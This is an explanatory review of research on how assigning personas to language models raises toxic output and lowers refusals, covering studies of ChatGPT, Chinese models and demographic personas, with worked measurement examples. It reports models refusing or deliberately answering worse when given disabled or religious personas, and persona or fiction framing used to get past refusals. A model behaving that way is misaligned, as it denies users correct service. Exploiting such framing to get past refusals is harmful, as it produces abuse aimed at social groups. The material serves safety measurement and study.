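# Toxic and harmful output from language models that are assigned a persona

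## What does it mean to give a model a persona, and how is harm measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat products built on these models answer by default as a polite assistant and decline many requests for insults, hate or help with crime. Whoever writes the model's instructions can also tell it to speak as somebody else, such as a dictator, a woman from a particular country, a film villain or "a bad person". Researchers call such an identity a persona, and they study how much it makes the model less likely to refuse. *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), an early large study, found that a persona could make ChatGPT's output up to six times as toxic. That figure depends on how the model behaves without the persona and on how toxicity is measured.

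### From many speakers to one default

Developers first train a language model only to predict how documents in a very large body of text continue, which produces a base model. Many different people and characters speak in that text, so continuing a passage well requires keeping track of who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which a man has to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, and writes her a lukewarm reference. Producing that ending requires some representation of what both people believe and want. The same is true of continuing a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum.

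A base model can serve as a makeshift assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript of an assistant giving helpful answers, because the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. One early method placed fourteen such conversations before the user's question. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and "the Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The model learns to refuse requests at this stage. Marks and colleagues think post-training mainly refines one of the many characters the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

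A model can be given a persona through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) describes the system prompt as the default setting of a language-model product. It often tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. Replacing that line with an instruction to talk like Nelson Mandela assigns the model a persona. Deshpande and colleagues assigned personas this way, using one fixed template that told ChatGPT to copy the person's style and vocabulary for the whole conversation.

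Assigning a persona through a system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effects of post-training remain. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of personas in programming tasks, treats the persona as a "soft instruction" that can conflict with the model's default disposition to help. One model followed a librarian persona at the expense of writing code, while a model from another family did not. The study observed only the models' behaviour, not how they resolve the conflict internally, and heavier training on role-play could also explain the difference. So a system prompt can assign a new persona, but how much of the default Assistant character remains varies from model to model.

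### Kinds of persona

Experiments assign four kinds of persona. The most familiar is a named person. In Deshpande and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, 69 of the 90 personas are historical figures, including dictators, journalists and athletes. The second kind is a demographic identity, which specifies only a group, such as a religion, gender or nationality. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, notes that models draw on statistical stereotypes when they play these personas. The third is a fictional character, such as one from a novel, and the fourth is a moral character, which may be described as simply as "a good person". The ChatGPT study included nine of these simple descriptions because they define a character without depending on how the model portrays a real figure.

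The fourth kind of persona is a set of traits. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 25 personas from the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), setting each trait high, low or moderate and describing each profile in about fifty words. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) does something similar with HEXACO, a related scheme that adds honesty-humility.

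The types of persona overlap. "Amit from India", one of the ChatGPT personas, has a name but specifies little beyond a sex and a country, so it works more like a demographic identity. Wording also matters. The Machiavellian and the narcissist in Li and colleagues' set have identical trait profiles and differ only in their framing and sample dialogues.

All of these describe who is speaking, but researchers also use "persona" for the person the model is speaking to. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into these two kinds, role-playing and personalization. A persona in the system prompt can be of either kind. For example, a template in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) puts the user's name there, and the model remains the Assistant. A user's persona can matter for safety too. *Who's asking?* (2024) tested whether refusals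 depend on how the model pictures the user, for example as selfish or law-abiding. This second sense is common in safety benchmarks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines a persona as a semi-fictional representation of a user, who may be typical, malicious or vulnerable. A report that a model "failed with malicious personas" could therefore mean that the model was playing a malicious character or that it was responding to a malicious user.

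Researchers can also give a model a persona without mentioning it in the prompt, using a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that carry information about the text so far. To make a model less agreeable, a researcher runs pairs of passages through it, one agreeable and one disagreeable, and takes the average difference between the two sets of activations. This difference is a list of numbers, called a direction, that represents the trait. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes pushes the reply towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the reply away. Li and colleagues used 200 pairs for each trait and added the directions at layers 8 to 15 of a 32-layer model, summing them when a persona had several traits.

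### Toxic speech and harmful assistance

Toxic speech and harmful assistance need separate tests. When ChatGPT spoke as Steve Jobs in the 2023 study, it called the European Union "a bureaucratic nightmare" run by self-serving officials, which is abusive but helps nobody commit a crime. A polite guide to laundering money would help someone commit a crime without being abusive. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has separate rules for crime and hate. A reply about crime fails if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" the act, but facts about crime are acceptable. A reply fails the hate rule if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics. These don't include profession or politics, so a persona that insults lawyers could get a high toxicity score and still pass.

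Some evidence suggests that a persona can change toxic speech or harmful assistance without changing both. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona answered unsafe requests more often than the same models without one, in every category except discrimination, the category closest to toxic speech. They also refused more harmless requests, so the persona had not just made them more compliant. The ChatGPT study's prompts asked for remarks about people and things or for the continuation of a phrase, so it barely measured harmful assistance.

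Harm is harder to judge in fiction. The AILuminate rules allow a character in a story to say things that the system may not say in conversation. For example, in a scene about a bank robbery, one robber may urge the other on. This rule is hard to apply to an assigned persona, which is a character but talks directly to the user outside any story. Two careful judges could disagree about the same reply for this reason alone.

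### Three measures, applied to ten replies

The toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 that an automatic classifier gives a piece of text. Most of the older studies take it from Perspective API, a free service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Deshpande and colleagues sampled five replies for each pairing of a persona with a subject and reported the highest score, so their figures will tend to exceed the score of a typical reply.

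The probability of responding is the share of requests for toxic text that the model answers instead of refusing. The same study detected refusals by matching phrases, such as an opening apology or the words "language model" anywhere in the reply. A hand check of 200 replies found no errors.

The harmful response rate is the share of replies that a judge marks as harmful. Many papers call it the attack success rate. *SGM* (2025), a study of models that read images as well as text, writes it as

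HaR = 1 − (1/|D|) Σ I(d),

where D is the set of replies and I(d) is 1 for a harmless reply and 0 for a harmful one.

The three can differ widely. In an invented example, one model with one persona receives six requests for insulting text and four for help with a fraud.

| Reply | Request | What the model does | Toxicity score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insult | Refuses with an apology | 0.05 | Harmless |
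| 2 | Insult | Refuses in character, no apology | 0.05 | Harmless |
| 3 | Insult | Crudely abuses an ethnic group | 0.90 | Harmful |
| 4 | Insult | Crudely abuses a religious group | 0.80 | Harmful |
| 5 | Insult | Argues politely that a group is inferior | 0.20 | Harmful |
| 6 | Insult | Mocks a profession | 0.50 | Harmless |
| 7 | Fraud | Refuses with an apology | 0.05 | Harmless |
| 8 | Fraud | Refuses and swears at the user | 0.65 | Harmless |
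| 9 | Fraud | Politely gives a working plan | 0.05 | Harmful |
| 10 | Fraud | Agrees, but gives only vague advice | 0.05 | Harmful |

The model answers four of the six requests for insults, so the probability of responding is 4/6, or 0.67. Phrase matching would miss the refusal in reply 2 and give 5/6, or 0.83. The average toxicity score is 0.60 over the four insults and 0.33 over all ten replies. A study that kept only the highest score would report 0.90. The harmful response rate is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. Reply 9 is arguably the most dangerous of the ten, but it ties for the lowest toxicity score.

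That 50% also depends on the judge. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compared judges and found that some check only whether a reply is unsafe. More recent judges also check whether it is relevant and useful to the person who made the request. Such a judge would probably not count reply 10 as harmful, which would lower the rate to 40%. The grading instructions in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) are similarly strict, reserving the top rating for replies that someone could clearly use for harm without further information. They also tell the judge to ignore an apparent refusal if dangerous content follows it.

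Judges' labels are imperfect but far from arbitrary. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open model built to classify unsafe text, and had three people independently label 100 replies. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.71. For three automatic judges compared on 1,500 replies, it was 0.665. Agreement at that level can support claims about large differences between personas better than claims about differences of a few percentage points.

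### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that it was never fit for the central role it came to play. One objection is that the toxicity score reflects the classifier's confidence, under an assumed even split of toxic and non-toxic text, rather than the severity or prevalence of toxicity. *SGM* treats the score as severity. But a reply that scores 0.8 is not thereby twice as hurtful as one that scores 0.4, and "six times as toxic", a ratio on the same scale, does not mean six times as hurtful.

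The errors also follow a pattern. Perspective scores a short text without information about its speaker, target or history, and relies on surface features. It overrates the toxicity of African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and in Jigsaw's early tests it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. It mistakes counterspeech, which answers hate and may quote it, for hate. It also systematically misses implicit hostility, which uses no rude words and relies on what the reader already knows. Scores vary by language as well. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

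Assigning a persona changes a model's style as well as its content, which makes toxicity scores harder to interpret. A persona that swears or speaks in dialect may score higher without being more hostile, and a bigoted persona that speaks politely may score lower. A modest gap between two personas that talk differently is therefore weak evidence about which is more harmful, but a jump from near zero to well above one half, for the same model and the same requests, is harder to attribute to style. The scoring service also read only the first 501 characters of each reply, less than a hundred words of English, so it missed any abuse that came later.

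Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings that the ChatGPT study also drew on, in which a later version of the service labelled 49% fewer of the same prompts as toxic.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline, but from January 2027 nobody will be able to score new replies with Perspective. The alternatives also have faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data and rates profanity as toxic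 whatever the intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Llama Guard takes its definition of harm from a written policy, so its verdicts depend on who wrote the policy. Anyone who repeats the older persona experiments with a new classifier will also have to rerun the default Assistant and score it with that classifier to make a meaningful comparison.

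## How toxic does a model become when it speaks as a named person or "a bad person"?

The 2023 ChatGPT study by Deshpande and colleagues, the source of the "six times" figure, most needs such a rerun. Its results are out of date because it tested only gpt-3.5-turbo, in March 2023, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. But later researchers have borrowed its personas and wording, so its results still influence how people discuss toxic personas.

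### The ChatGPT experiment

Deshpande and colleagues gave ChatGPT each of their 90 personas and set it two tasks. The first was to say something about a subject from a list of more than 120, which included countries, religions, races, professions and ordinary verbs such as "singing". They collected five replies for each pairing of persona and subject, across several wordings of the request, for a total of 324,450 texts. The second task was to continue 2,000 unfinished phrases from RealToxicityPrompts, drawn evenly from ten bands of toxicity, so some were harmless and others already abusive. They collected one reply per phrase for each persona, or 180,000 in all.

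| Persona | Toxicity score, requests about a subject | Probability of responding | Toxicity score, phrase completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
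| Politicians in democracies (average) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Sportspeople (average) | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

Telling ChatGPT to speak as a good person roughly halved its toxicity score, so a persona doesn't by itself make a model abusive. But every persona in the table raised the probability of responding. "A good person" raised it only slightly, but "a normal person", which specifies almost nothing about the character, nearly tripled it. In this model, simply being told to adopt a persona seems to have weakened refusals, while the character determined what the model then wrote.

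No group of real people came close to "a bad person" in toxicity. Dictators averaged about 3.6 times the default score, and businesspeople scored barely above it. In the phrase completions, the dictators lost most of their effect (0.16 against a default of 0.09), while "a nasty person" kept its effect. One possible reason is that a model can apply a plain moral description to any sentence, but can imitate Mao Zedong or Idi Amin recognisably mainly when it has a topic to give opinions on.

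### Where "six times" comes from

The headline ratio divides the score for "a terrible person" by the score for no persona (0.64 / 0.11 ≈ 5.8). Because the no-persona score is so small, slight changes in it shift the ratio considerably. Deshpande and colleagues give that score a margin of ±0.02, within which the ratio ranges from 4.9 to 7.1. If the score for "a good person" were the baseline instead, the ratio would be almost 11.

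Keeping only the highest of five scores could raise or lower the ratio. ChatGPT without a persona usually refused, so its worst reply out of five might be much worse than its typical one, which would lower the ratio. But the team say they measured toxicity only when the model responded. In that case, the default often had just one or two scored replies, against nearly five for "a terrible person", which would raise the ratio. The phrase completions avoid both problems because they involved only one reply each. Their ratio was 5.4 for "a terrible person" and 5.9 for "a nasty person", so the sixfold increase doesn't depend on picking the worst reply.

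Toxicity also depends on the request. Most of the analysis used negative requests, such as one to say something bad about the subject. Averaged over the personas, responses to these requests scored 0.28 for toxicity, compared with 0.17 for neutral requests to say something about the subject. Responses to explicit requests for something toxic scored 0.32, although ChatGPT answered only 55% of those requests and all of the neutral ones. So the sixfold figure reflects both the instruction to be terrible and the user's request for something nasty.

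More than 8% of replies to neutral requests still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and the worst scored 0.90. Deshpande and colleagues see this as a danger to users who never asked for abuse. However, seven of the 90 personas, or 7.8%, were descriptions of unpleasant people, such as "a hateful person". If those seven answered neutral requests in character, they could account for nearly all of the 8%, and someone chatting with a model that speaks as an athlete would run a much smaller risk. It is impossible to tell without a breakdown by persona.

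A reply that scores 0.64 counts as toxic but is not always hateful. One of the study's printed examples with that score is a rant about walking, in the voice of the conservative journalist Andrew Breitbart, that complains about pedestrians who block the pavement. By contrast, a reply from "a hateful person" that scored 0.81 resembles hate speech, because it attacks a country for its immigrants and for granting rights to LGBTQ people.

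### Why some people scored higher than others

Scores varied widely between individuals, even within the same group. Among male politicians, Nelson Mandela scored 0.13, Jawaharlal Nehru 0.14, Winston Churchill 0.23 and Richard Nixon 0.35, close to the average for dictators. ChatGPT answered 42% of requests when speaking as Mandela and 75% when speaking as Nixon. In the phrase completions, though, the same politicians all scored between 0.11 and 0.14.

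To explain these differences, Deshpande and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for the probability that each persona was "good" or "bad", because ChatGPT often did not give a rating. The probability of "bad" had a correlation of 0.7 with the persona's average toxicity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Statistically, the rating accounts for about half of the variation in toxicity. The team conclude that how a model rates a person affects how toxic its output is when it speaks as that person, and that this spreads the model's biases in a way that is hard to notice.

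The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The opinion came from a different model, but both models presumably learned the same reputations from similar text. If the calculation included the simple personas, "a bad person" and its synonyms would strengthen the correlation almost by definition. A reputation for blunt speech may also matter as much as a reputation for wickedness. Journalists scored well above politicians in democracies, and few people would call journalists the worse group, but columnists write harsh opinions as part of their job. One of the highest-scoring examples, at 0.92, is a profane complaint about children in the voice of Hunter S. Thompson, who was famous for writing that way.

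Male personas scored 0.26 for toxicity and female personas 0.22. Republican politicians scored 0.27 and Democrats 0.25, while conservative and liberal journalists scored nearly the same. The difference between the sexes is unreliable because all 15 dictators are men, and if the male average includes them, they could explain the whole gap. The list also puts Medford Stanton Evans, a man, among the female journalists. Later studies of demographic personas give better evidence on this question.

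### Which groups drew the most abuse

Averaged over all the personas, replies about sexual orientations had the highest toxicity score, 0.33, and replies about races the lowest, 0.22. Replies about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 and those about Africans 0.10, and ChatGPT was more toxic about men and non-binary people than about women. These rankings are odd, because studies of online abuse usually find more of it aimed at women and Africans than at men and Northern Europeans. Replies about bisexual and asexual people were more toxic than those about heterosexual people, which is the familiar pattern. When ChatGPT spoke as a dictator, it was more toxic about countries in Europe and the Americas than about those in Africa and Asia, and it was especially toxic about former colonial powers, although the requests never mentioned politics.

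Deshpande and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal. If the people who rated ChatGPT's replies penalised abuse of some groups more consistently than abuse of others, the model would have learned to avoid some kinds of abuse more than others, and that difference could remain when a persona weakens refusals. Classifier errors are a less likely cause. Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions gay people, which could have raised the figure for sexual orientation. But the same kind of error occurs with the names of other groups that are often abused, so it would have raised the score for Africans too.

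### Words that real people never said

A toxic reply in Steve Jobs's voice attributes invented insults to a real person, which Deshpande and colleagues call potentially defamatory. A lawsuit would fail in most of their cases, because they asked ChatGPT to list dead people, and English and American law generally doesn't recognise defamation of the dead. But the list also includes Elizabeth Dole and Kay Bailey Hutchison, who were both alive at the time, and one of the printed examples imitates Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress. In the abstract of the December 2023 version, they dropped the sentence about defamation and added a claim that the results showed violations of the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a White House document that was not legally binding.

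A model speaking as a named person can cause harm that a toxicity score can't detect. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes models that imitated real politicians and used details from their lives to argue plausibly for positions those politicians had not taken. Such a speech could score near zero for toxicity and still mislead voters about what their representative believes.

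### Chinese models and the sixtyfold increase

The 2023 study covered only ChatGPT, not the newer GPT-4. Ashwin Kalyan, a co-author of the study, said in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT can turn toxic just by changing its assigned persona, researchers say* that it wouldn't surprise him if other models had similar biases. The most thorough test of that guess is *Evaluating Prompt-Driven Chinese Large Language Models* (2025). Liu, Feng and colleagues translated the ChatGPT study's personas into Chinese, leaving out those that seemed inappropriate in a Chinese context, and asked Qwen-Turbo, a commercial model from Alibaba, about 240 social groups in Chinese society. From about 390,000 replies, they concluded that some combinations of persona and group made the model up to 60 times as toxic as its default.

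The sixtyfold increase isn't comparable to ChatGPT's sixfold one. Toxicity scores stop at 1, so a sixtyfold increase is possible only where the default score is below 1/60, or about 0.017. From ChatGPT's default of 0.11, even the maximum score of 1 would be only a ninefold increase. A lower default score therefore allows a larger ratio. If one model goes from 0.005 to 0.20 and another from 0.05 to 0.50, the ratios are 40 and 10, but the second model ends up far more toxic. Low defaults also make the ratio sensitive to tiny errors, so if the first model's true default is 0.01, its ratio drops to 20. The sixtyfold figure is also an extreme drawn from some 20,000 pairings of persona and group, while the sixfold figure compares averages.

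In May 2026 Liu and colleagues revised the paper, adding DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Tencent's Hunyuan and expanding the collection to more than 1.4 million texts. For each persona and wording of the request, they now report the median ratio to the default across social groups, which reduces the influence of single extreme cases. "A hateful person" reached about 9.4 times the default in Qwen when the request asked for something toxic, and "a nasty person" passed 10 times in DeepSeek even with milder requests. In Hunyuan the ratios for strongly negative personas mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3. The largest ratio, above 40, came from Ernie when "a dreadful person" had to say something good about a group. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this ratio to a default close to zero.

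Ernie's toxicity score rose by the largest ratio, but DeepSeek's rose by the most points. A regression estimated how much each type of persona added to the score. A group of ancient and medieval rulers added nearly 0.40 in DeepSeek, the largest increase, and about 0.135 in Qwen. The simple descriptions, good and bad together, added about 0.21 in Ernie and 0.075 in Hunyuan. Hunyuan changed least by either measure, perhaps because it started out refusing nearly half of all requests.

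ChatGPT answered more often and wrote more toxic text when given its nastiest personas. In the Chinese models, refusals and toxicity often changed independently. Every simple persona, including "a good person", made DeepSeek more likely to refuse, but the negative ones still made its answers much more toxic. In Qwen, "a good person" reduced refusals more than the negative descriptions did but left toxicity about the same, so a drop in refusals doesn't prove that a persona has made a model abusive.

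### How often the Chinese models refused

Liu and colleagues detected refusals with a trained classifier because matching stock phrases missed too many. Phrase matching marked 24.5% of Qwen's replies as refusals, and the classifier marked 29.5%. People read 100 of the replies that only the classifier had marked and agreed that 98 were refusals. The ChatGPT study used phrase matching, so its probabilities of responding may be somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier only on Qwen's replies, so it may miss phrases that other models use to refuse.

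Models refused more often when assigned female personas than male ones. Of 24 comparisons across four models and six wordings, 11 were statistically significant, all in this direction. Qwen showed the difference for all four negative wordings, Ernie for only one. In 2023, ChatGPT had shown a difference in the same direction, answering 63% of requests as a woman and 67% as a man. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models associate women with caution and empathy. That may be right, but the male and female personas were different people, and their reputations could also explain the difference. A cleaner test would change only the character's sex.

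The models refused most often when the request concerned sexual orientation, disease, disability, race, ethnicity or religion, and seldom when it concerned age or education. Some of the worst replies were about groups that a safety team might not think to protect. As "a nasty person", DeepSeek scored 0.92 on younger sisters and 0.86 on middle-school students, and Qwen's worst score, 0.72, was for rural people. This fits the suspicion that post-training teaches models caution about particular groups rather than a general reluctance to insult people. Sexual orientation is an exception because it drew both many refusals and some of the most toxic answers.

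Repeating a refused request often got an answer. Over ten identical attempts, refusals fell from about 30% to below 20% in Qwen, from 20% to 8% in Ernie, and from nearly 50% to just over 30% in Hunyuan. Some or all of this decline may result from the way Liu and colleagues count refusals. They count a request as refused only if the model refuses every time, so each extra attempt gives the model another chance to answer. Still, the figures show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

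### A second model as editor

Liu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. They reran the requests that had produced Qwen's 1,000 most toxic replies, with a second model checking each new answer. If the answer was harmful or offensive, the checker explained what was wrong and Qwen tried again, up to three times. The checker was another copy of Qwen in one version of the test and a version of Ernie in the other.

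The median toxicity score fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.1–0.3. It fell further when Ernie checked the replies than when Qwen checked its own, and Qwen often used up all the permitted attempts. But the experiment probably overstates the benefit. The team picked the 1,000 replies because they were the worst, and Qwen's output varies from one attempt to the next, so fresh replies to the same requests would have scored lower on average even without a checker. A fair comparison needs a group of requests that Qwen answers again without a checker. The team tried the remedy only on Qwen, and a product that adopted it would have to pay for several extra model calls whenever a reply failed the check.

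### Western models since 2023

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ChatGPT experiment on newer Western models, with named people and a default for comparison. The closest work changes an important part of the experiment. For example, *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* includes GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B but assigns personality traits rather than the identities of known people.

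The largest recent test of refusals is *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study meant to produce training data for hate-speech detectors. The researchers asked three commercial models for hostile remarks about 34 groups, either directly or in the voice of invented characters. They took some characters from a general collection and derived others from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. Each model received 3,400 requests in each condition. With a persona, refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% in GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% in Claude 3 Haiku.

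These large drops can't be attributed to the persona alone, because the persona requests, unlike the direct ones, also presented the task as fiction, which makes models more willing to write offensive dialogue. The models were also small, and two of the three date from 2024. A model that doesn't refuse may still write something mild. In the full dataset, where half the requests asked for positive views, a panel of six automatic judges labelled 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's answers as hate speech, compared with 18.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that almost never refused.

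Unlike the other experiments, *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) compares the models with the people they were imitating. Six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek replied to real posts from political arguments on X in the place of 1,186 real users. The instructions never asked for toxic replies. About 5% of the users' own replies scored above 0.6 for toxicity. When the models were given only a user's political leaning, they seldom wrote anything toxic. When they were given the user's profile and 30 of their posts, they wrote toxic replies more often, and Google's models did so more often than the users themselves.

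Some of that increase must come from the posts, since a model given insults is likely to write some. To check for exaggeration, Nudo and colleagues ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 posts the model was given. Faithful imitation would have spread the replies evenly across the user's range, but replies from nearly all the models tended to fall in the more toxic half. Those from Google's models clustered at the top, at least as toxic as the worst post in the sample.

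## Do demographic identities make a model more harmful?

A persona such as Nelson Mandela or Richard Nixon brings a reputation and a way of speaking, so the gaps between male and female personas in ChatGPT and the Chinese models don't isolate the effect of sex. When the persona is only "a woman" or "a Muslim person", any change in behaviour has to come from what the model associates with that group or phrase. Researchers who assign such labels have found more evidence of wrong answers and needless refusals than of abuse.

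### Early tests on chatbots

UnitPersonaBias, the first framework for measuring harm from demographic personas, appeared in 2021. In tests of two chatbots, Blender and DialoGPT, adopting a persona could make harmful replies less common than they were without one. The amount of harm also depended on the persona.

Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, extended the framework to four models (Blender, ChatGPT and the small open models Alpaca and Vicuna) and 162 personas, mostly groups and occupations. They measured five kinds of harm: offensive replies, toxic replies to toxic prompts, disrespect for people, agreement with stereotypes and agreement with toxic remarks. Classifiers marked each reply pass or fail.

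On average, the personas made little difference. The pass rate for offensiveness was 93.7% without a persona and 94.5% with one. The largest drop, from 87.6% to 83.1%, was in replies to toxic prompts, and nearly all of it came from Alpaca. Every persona lowered Alpaca's pass rate on that test, including "a man", which took it from 83.5% to 54.2%. The persona instruction itself seems to have caused the drop, rather than any particular identity.

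Toxicity varied much more between individual personas in ChatGPT than in Vicuna. The table shows what share of replies to 1,000 very toxic prompts scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API.

| Persona | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 19% |
| Muslim | 1% | 22% |
| White | 4% | 24% |
| Woman | 9% | 19% |
| Man | 11% | 20% |
| Gay | 17% | 24% |
| Adolf Hitler | 19% | 27% |
| African American | 26% | 22% |
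| Black | 26% | 23% |
| Lower class | 33% | 23% |

ChatGPT produced toxic replies more often as a Black person than as Hitler. The instruction to "speak like" the persona encourages it to imitate dialect, and the Perspective classifier overrates the toxicity of African-American English. But dialect can't explain all of the toxicity. In one printed example, ChatGPT as a lower-class person repeated a sexual insult from the prompt and agreed that the woman should be driven out. An imitation of Black or working-class speech that relies on swearing is also a stereotype, even if the classifier exaggerates its toxicity.

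In Vicuna, the standard deviation across all the personas was only about 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, random variation between replies could produce up to 1.3 points, so the personas may have had almost no effect.

Stereotype agreement varied most in ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, but the test was crude. Wan and colleagues used a sentiment classifier and counted any positive-sounding reply as agreement. If a persona made ChatGPT more cheerful, a reply could therefore count as agreement even when it disagreed with the stereotype.

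### Wrong answers instead of insults

A model can treat a group unfairly without writing anything offensive. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Bias Runs Deep*, 2023) asked ChatGPT whether disability affects mathematical ability, and it rejected the idea. But when they told it to be a physically disabled person and gave it a maths problem, it often apologised that its disability prevented it from doing calculations. It solved the same problem when they told it to be an able-bodied person.

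The team tested 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics on 24 sets of questions with known answers, covering subjects such as chemistry, law, programming and moral judgment. They worded the persona instruction in three ways, ran each version three times and averaged the results. Their baseline persona was "a human". The model scored about the same with it as with no persona, so being told to adopt an identity did not by itself make the model less accurate.

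The main model tested was the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. It scored more than 35% below the human baseline when assigned the persona of a physically disabled person or a religious person. These drops are relative, so a model that normally answers 60 of 100 questions correctly would answer fewer than 39 correctly. The physically disabled persona did significantly worse than the able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 question sets. The personas "a man", "a woman" and "a Caucasian person" showed no significant overall drop, and "an African person" did significantly worse than the baseline on only four sets.

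Many of the errors were abstentions, in which the model declined to answer and blamed the persona's supposed limitations. Abstentions made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for the race, gender and political personas. To find out whether the model also reasoned worse, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on questions both had answered. The gaps often shrank, but some remained large. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona.

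Toxic speech demeans the people it describes, whereas a wrong answer or an abstention gives worse service to whoever is using the persona, perhaps a disabled person who has customised an assistant to resemble them. A toxicity classifier would score a polite apology near zero, and a study of harmful requests would count a refusal as a success. To detect this harm, researchers need to ask questions the model can answer and compare the results with those from another persona.

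The instructions may have encouraged the problem. One required the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", and the other two required strict faithfulness to the identity. This would justify wrong answers on a chemistry exam from a model playing a medieval peasant, but a physical disability implies nothing about someone's knowledge of law or history, so that limitation must have come from the model. Telling the model not to refuse or not to stereotype barely helped. Making the persona "a physically disabled historian" for history questions reduced the gap considerably, but developers can do that only if they know the subject in advance.

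The size of the effect varied between models. In smaller tests with 12 personas, one instruction and one run, GPT-4-Turbo did significantly worse than the human baseline with five personas, and Llama-2-70B did so with ten. The November 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo did worse with all 12, so it was more affected than its predecessor. The effect also varied with the wording of the instruction. In the main model, the disabled persona's average drop across question sets was 40% over the three wordings but 53% with one of them.

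### How wording can look like a persona effect

The most toxic persona that Wan and colleagues tested in ChatGPT was "a sewer". It appears in their list of occupations and presumably means someone who sews, but ChatGPT probably took it to mean a drain. Told to speak like a sewer, ChatGPT gave toxic replies to 54% of the toxic prompts. This persona alone accounts for roughly 30% of the variance across ChatGPT's personas on that test.

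Most wording effects are harder to spot. Models can respond differently to two instructions that mean the same thing, so a difference between two personas may come from the wording of the instructions. In the invented example below, a model refuses 9% of harmless requests on average, whatever its persona, but each phrasing moves the rate up or down. The researchers try five phrasings of each persona, with 1,000 requests for each.

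| Phrasing | Neutral assistant | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| 5 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Average | 9% | 9% | 9% |

A study that used only the first phrasing would find that the model refuses women more than twice as often as men. The seven-point gap would be more than five times its standard error, making it highly significant in a conventional test. Adding requests would make the result look even stronger, because the test accounts for chance differences between replies but not between phrasings. The neutral column shows that this result would be misleading, because synonyms for the same role differ by eight points, more than the supposed effect of gender.

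Testing many personas makes the problem worse. Scores for the neutral phrasings have a standard deviation of about three points. If scores for 162 personas varied only by that much, the highest and lowest would typically be about 17 points apart. A paper that reported only those two scores would appear to have found a large bias.

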